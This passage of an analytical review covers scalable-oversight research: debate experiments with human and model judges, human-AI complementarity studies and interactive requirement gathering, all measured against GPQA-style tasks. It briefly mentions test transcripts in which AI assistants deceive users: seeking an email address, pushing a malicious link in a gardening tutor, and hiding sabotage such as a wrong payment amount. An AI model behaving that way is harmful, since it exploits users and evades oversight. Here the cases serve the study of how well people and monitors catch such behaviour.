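One critic tried two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6. It announced that the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the program was right fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but so was the critic. The first step reaches one end, and from there a random walk takes four steps on average to reach the other, which makes five. Another critic had tried the same case, calculated 6 and concluded that the formula matched. The judge gave the program a 59% chance after that criticism. In both cases it seems to have relied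 on the critic's number, although the sum takes two lines. (This judge had to answer in a single word without reasoning, so a more thoughtful one might have noticed.)

Elasky and colleagues present the transfer to harder-to-check tasks as a hypothesis. They hope that a debate can break a large judgement into small objections that a weak judge can assess one at a time. Some disputes about GPQA questions would probably break down this way. A historian can see from a diagram that tert-butoxide is larger than ethoxide, or notice that a debater has confused two units. Other disputes depend on knowing what usually happens in a laboratory, which a historian can't learn from having the question broken into smaller parts. How far the results on code carry over to science depends on how common the first kind of dispute is, which nobody has measured. An easy way to start would be for specialists to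 read GPQA debates and mark whether the judge could have checked the decisive claim.

Kenton and colleagues are more cautious still, expecting persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer. For such tasks they suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would let researchers run the experiment, but it has the same weakness as an answer key revised with the help of models. If the stronger model shares a misconception with the model in training, researchers will count the shared mistake as a success.

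## 2025 to 2026: experiments with human supervisors

Every judge in the debates about code, puzzles and mathematics was a language model. GPQA's makers had wanted human judges, and a few teams went back to human supervisors in 2025 and 2026. The experiments described here measure how much AI helps people who don't know the answer, though none of them is the GPQA debate that the NYU group had planned. They also show how difficult it has become to find out what people know without AI help.

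### Debates about little-known technologies

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a debate experiment with 507 human judgments. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants.

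Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two narrower claims on the same subject, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Participants rated their confidence, read a three-round debate or questioned a single consultant for three rounds, and then answered again.

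| What participants did between the two answers | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57%, 73% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58%, 68% |
| Read a debate, with a group discussion to follow | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56%, 66% |
| Read a debate, with a discussion with two AI models to follow | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63%, 71% |
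| Read a debate, then judged a different claim about the same technology | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53%, 57% |

The main result, in the second row, is a gain of 16 points (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. Unlike the debaters in the QuALITY experiments, these debaters had no hidden text to quote, so the judges had to rely on the arguments alone. In that respect, the experiment is closer to GPQA than most earlier work with human judges was.

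The 16-point gain comes from only 92 people. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. The group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random switching would have raised its score somewhat. If the 23 people who changed their minds had done so at random, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer. Nineteen is more than that, but part of the gain is probably due to the low starting score.

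Two other groups read a debate before a discussion. Until the discussion, they had done the same thing as the 92 people, so the results up to that point can be pooled. Neither of the two groups' gains is statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, 324 people's accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. I think about ten points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker still. After the session, the debate group was nine points ahead of the 80 people in the consultancy group, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, but with a margin of about 17.

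### Balanced beliefs and simple disputes

Carro and colleagues wanted about half the participants in each group to start with the false general belief, to see whether debate corrected people who were mistaken and whether it misled those who were right. The split was already fairly even, and they randomly dropped answers from the larger side where it wasn't.

Most of the improvement came from people who began with the false belief. Their accuracy on the narrower claims rose from 20% to 44%, while the others' rose from 62% to 70%. Neither gain is statistically significant by itself. The average gain depends on how many participants held the false belief. If only one in ten had, and each group had improved by the same amount, the average would have been about 10 points instead of 16. Even after reading the debate, the people who began with the false belief were wrong more often than right, which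 is a discouraging result for using debate to correct badly misinformed supervisors.

The set of claims is small as well. The 92 judges were spread across ten technologies, or about nine for each, so one unusually easy technology could noticeably move the total. The researchers wrote all the claims themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a specialist might well dispute.

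I'm more concerned about how simple the disputes were. In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater with the false claim had to argue that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, and said "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The opponent pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but a historian judging a GPQA debate about a bulky base has no such fact to rely on. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the content is unfamiliar, not because they require several steps of reasoning, and that this limits how far the result generalises.

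Some of the results are useful for deciding how to combine judges. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and took a majority vote in each. Group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and reached 65% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62% in groups whose members talked to one another, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

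Judges' confidence was a partial guide to their accuracy. Of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, compared with about 61% of all the judges in that analysis. This group was still overconfident, and it made up little more than a quarter of the sample.

### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, most of which already knew the answers.

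| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. A judge that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points, so the commercial models' results are weak evidence of whether debate would help a judge that lacked the relevant knowledge. Gemma had plenty of room to improve, but it is a very small model, and reading the debates reduced its accuracy to chance. In 2024, its predecessor Gemma 7B had also been too weak a judge to benefit.

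To make room for improvement, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but it made no significant difference to the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debates when told to hold the true belief and slightly less accurate when told to hold the false one.

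A model told to hold a false belief still has the knowledge that contradicts it. The instructions also told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues concede that some of the mixed results may reflect how each model resolved that conflict. This seems likely to me, and it makes telling a model what to believe a poor substitute for using a judge that doesn't know the answer.

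### Combining human and AI judgments

In a debate, the judge always has the final say. Other researchers let the model decide most questions and consult people only where the model seems unsure. This can beat both the model and the people if they make different mistakes and the model's confidence shows which questions to hand over. Let r be the share of questions that people decide, h their accuracy on those questions, and a the model's accuracy on the same questions. The gain over using the model alone is

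r(h − a).

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which human raters more careful than the study's online participants had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the share of verdicts that agreed served as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several online participants.

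On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide these sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012) but probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

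In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works more widely. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including QuALITY, Humanity's Last Exam, fact-finding questions, transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving a user, and 146 GPQA Diamond questions. Over 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. The researchers set aside 40% of the items to choose the cut-offs and dropped one source that the model had nearly mastered, which left 952 items for the test.

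On those 952 items, the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four questions, over the model alone. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

A perfect rule for choosing between the people's answers and the model's would have raised the score further, to 77.8%, because the people were right and the model was wrong on 85 questions (8.9%). The actual rule handed only nine of these to people. The model's confidence on the other 76 averaged 70%, too high to trigger a handover. Since the net gain was four questions, the rule must also have handed over about five that only the model had answered correctly.

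Even the 8.9% probably overstates what people contributed, because a guess is sometimes right where the model is wrong. Twenty-eight of the 85 items come from the deception transcripts, which required a yes-or-no judgement on whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The model misjudged 49 of these transcripts, and random guessing would have been right on about 24 or 25 of them. People's correct answers weren't all luck, though the numbers alone would hardly show that. Xu and colleagues read the transcripts and found a pattern in two of the three sets. In one, people noticed an assistant trying to get someone's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. In the other, people caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong payment amount.

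### The GPQA questions in the mixture

The test portion contained 88 of the 146 GPQA questions. Individual participants were right on 38.3% of these 88, majority votes on 44.3%, and GPT-5-mini on 68.2%.

That is a strikingly low score for a 2025 model, and Xu and colleagues do not explain it. Their selection of questions doesn't seem to be the cause, because they did not look for GPQA questions that the model would fail. They removed items with complex tables, long formulas or awkward formatting, which presumably accounts for most of the 52 missing Diamond questions. With 88 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way. A setting that limited the model's reasoning could also have lowered the score, since Grok 4 Fast scores 23 points lower on Diamond with reasoning switched off.

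Whatever the cause of the low score, it meant the experiment had 28 wrong answers on GPQA, whereas one of the best models would have given about three. The participants were right on nine of those 28, compared with the seven expected from random guessing among four options. On this evidence, lay participants do little better than chance at correcting a weak model's mistakes in graduate-level science, as GPQA's makers would have expected.

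The researchers also failed to shuffle GPQA's answer options. Its data file lists the correct answer first, so the correct answer was always Option 1. To check for bias, they compared how often people chose Option 1 on GPQA (38.2%) and on other multiple-choice sets (20.9%). But if Option 1 is always correct, the first figure is people's accuracy, and the comparison can't separate knowledge from a habit of picking the first option. Most participants would have seen only one or two GPQA questions among about 18, so few can have worked out the pattern.

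### Showing answers or showing evidence

Both teams also tried to improve people's accuracy on questions where the model was unsure. Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, ranging from search results alone to the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence.

| Help | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
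|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: none | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Xu and colleagues: two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Jain and colleagues: none | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Jain and colleagues: quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

With two candidate answers, people's overall accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from questions that the model had right, where the screen showed the correct answer with a reason and participants only had to recognise it. When the model's main answer was wrong, participants had to reject it and either choose the second suggestion or find a better answer alone. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and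 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also found cases in which people chose the first suggestion when the second was correct.

A supervisor of this kind mostly repeats the model's judgment. The score rises, but the catch rate, which matters more for oversight, barely changes.

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, search results with quotations worked better than other kinds of help because they gave people evidence to check without suggesting a conclusion. They were the only kind of help that improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. With this help, people's judgments on the low-confidence sentences raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Part of that increase may come from practice, because the researchers let earlier participants return for that round. In a cleaner comparison between separate groups, the quotations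 raised individual accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

One of the nine kinds of help was a short debate, in which two AI fact-checkers argued for opposite verdicts. It neither helped nor misled people. Jain and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored it because it contained twice as much text as any other kind of help. They also note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides. Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words a turn, which may be one reason their participants benefited more from the debates.

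By a later round, the participants had become better fact-checkers, and their individual accuracy on the whole set without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing participants the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence now made them perform worse. Results from beginners may therefore be a poor guide to what helps supervisors who do the job every day.

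Xu and colleagues tried a second method, in which the model broke each question into parts, answered the parts it was sure of, asked a person about the others, and combined the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that require looking up several facts. On the 12 GPQA questions in the low-confidence group, the method got one right, whereas the majority of unassisted people had got six. Twelve questions are too few to prove much, but the failures show where the method can go wrong. Some questions required the solver to weigh several kinds of chemical evidence at once, so the parts were no easier than the full question. On others, the model gave confident wrong answers to every part and never asked for help.

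The method failed completely on deception. In one transcript, an AI gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model broke the evaluation into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none of them asked whether the tutor was trying to deceive the user. Elasky and colleagues hope to break large judgments into small ones, which also requires someone to choose the right questions, though in a debate the opponent has a reason to raise the awkward ones.

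### Supervisors who know what they want

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies a non-expert who wants a website and knows roughly what it should do, but can't write the detailed requirements that a programmer or a coding model needs. This differs from a typical sandwiching experiment, where the non-expert doesn't know the right answer.

Their system turns the request into a tree of smaller decisions. At each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". It adjusts the remaining branches based on the answers, then writes a requirements document. The researchers scored this document by the share of individual requirements it met from a target document based on a real website.

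| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's relative gain from 35.9% with free conversation to 55.4%. But Gemini did worse with free conversation than with none. Compared with no conversation, the gain is nine points for Gemini, two for Claude and 19 for GPT-5.

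DeepSeek-R1, another language model, simulated the users in this table. It had read the target document and played the non-expert in 37 test cases. The researchers chose it partly because GPT-5 and Claude would not say they didn't know or didn't care, another sign that capable models are bad at playing ignorant supervisors. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1 matched the human annotators' agreed answer 68% of the time, close to the 72% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. Language models also wrote the target documents and did the scoring.

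Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but the researchers did not test another method with the same person. They also trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". This raised the score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding a reward for matching the target document raised it to 55.9%.

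This is thin evidence about human supervisors. The design is still interesting because the non-expert has information that the model can't look up, such as what website they want. A historian judging a GPQA chemistry question has no such advantage, and may be worse at chemistry than the chatbot.

### Whether anyone can still measure what non-experts know

To repeat the measurement behind GPQA's 34% non-expert score now, researchers would have to give people a browser but keep them from seeing AI answers. Large bonuses, which encouraged people to keep searching in the original study, would make this harder because they would now encourage people to ask a chatbot.

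Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books, and removed people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Those checks could miss someone who paid attention and took the time to consult a chatbot. The scores are better evidence that most people followed the instructions. The claims were easy for the commercial models, so widespread copying should have raised accuracy before the debate well above 50%, but it was 48% among the 324 people in the pooled groups. People could also have looked up the answer after the debate, but those in the consultancy group had the same opportunity and did not improve.

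Xu and colleagues allowed participants to use the web and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. They disabled copying and pasting, but participants could still give a question to an AI tool by photographing it with a phone. The participants' score of 38.3% on GPQA therefore doesn't measure what lay people know, and it can't show whether non-experts have improved since 2023.

A simple calculation shows how little copying would matter to someone glancing at the score. Let u be the share of answers that people copy from a chatbot, m the chatbot's accuracy and h people's accuracy without it. Then

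measured accuracy = u·m + (1 − u)·h.

If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and people guess whenever they don't copy it, a measured score of 38.3% means that they copied about a fifth of the answers. If they would have scored 34% without AI, they copied about 8%. In both cases, the result would look like an ordinary non-expert score.

The damage to an experiment can be much larger. Suppose judges would honestly score 30% alone and 60% after a debate. If a fifth of them use a chatbot when alone and score 90%, but don't use it when they have a debate to read, the baseline rises to 42% and the measured benefit of debate falls from 30 points to 18.

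Jain and colleagues had less need to guard against outside help, because looking things up online was part of the task and they wanted to measure what their assistant added to it. This is reasonable when real supervisors would have the same tools, but it leaves some doubt about why the participants improved between rounds. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether participants got better at checking facts or learned which chatbot to ask.

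Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem because the right answer depended on what the user wanted. Researchers can also avoid it in debates by using newly written stories that have never been online, but this brings back the information gap that GPQA's makers were trying to get away from.

For GPQA, the obvious solution is a supervised room without phones, where judges can use only a fixed collection of textbooks and saved web pages. This would be expensive but feasible. Assigning three non-experts to each of the 198 Diamond questions for 35 minutes apiece would take about 350 hours and cost roughly $35,000 at GPQA's original pay rate of nearly $100 an hour. The experimenters would have to exclude pages containing GPQA's questions and answers, which have been online since 2023.
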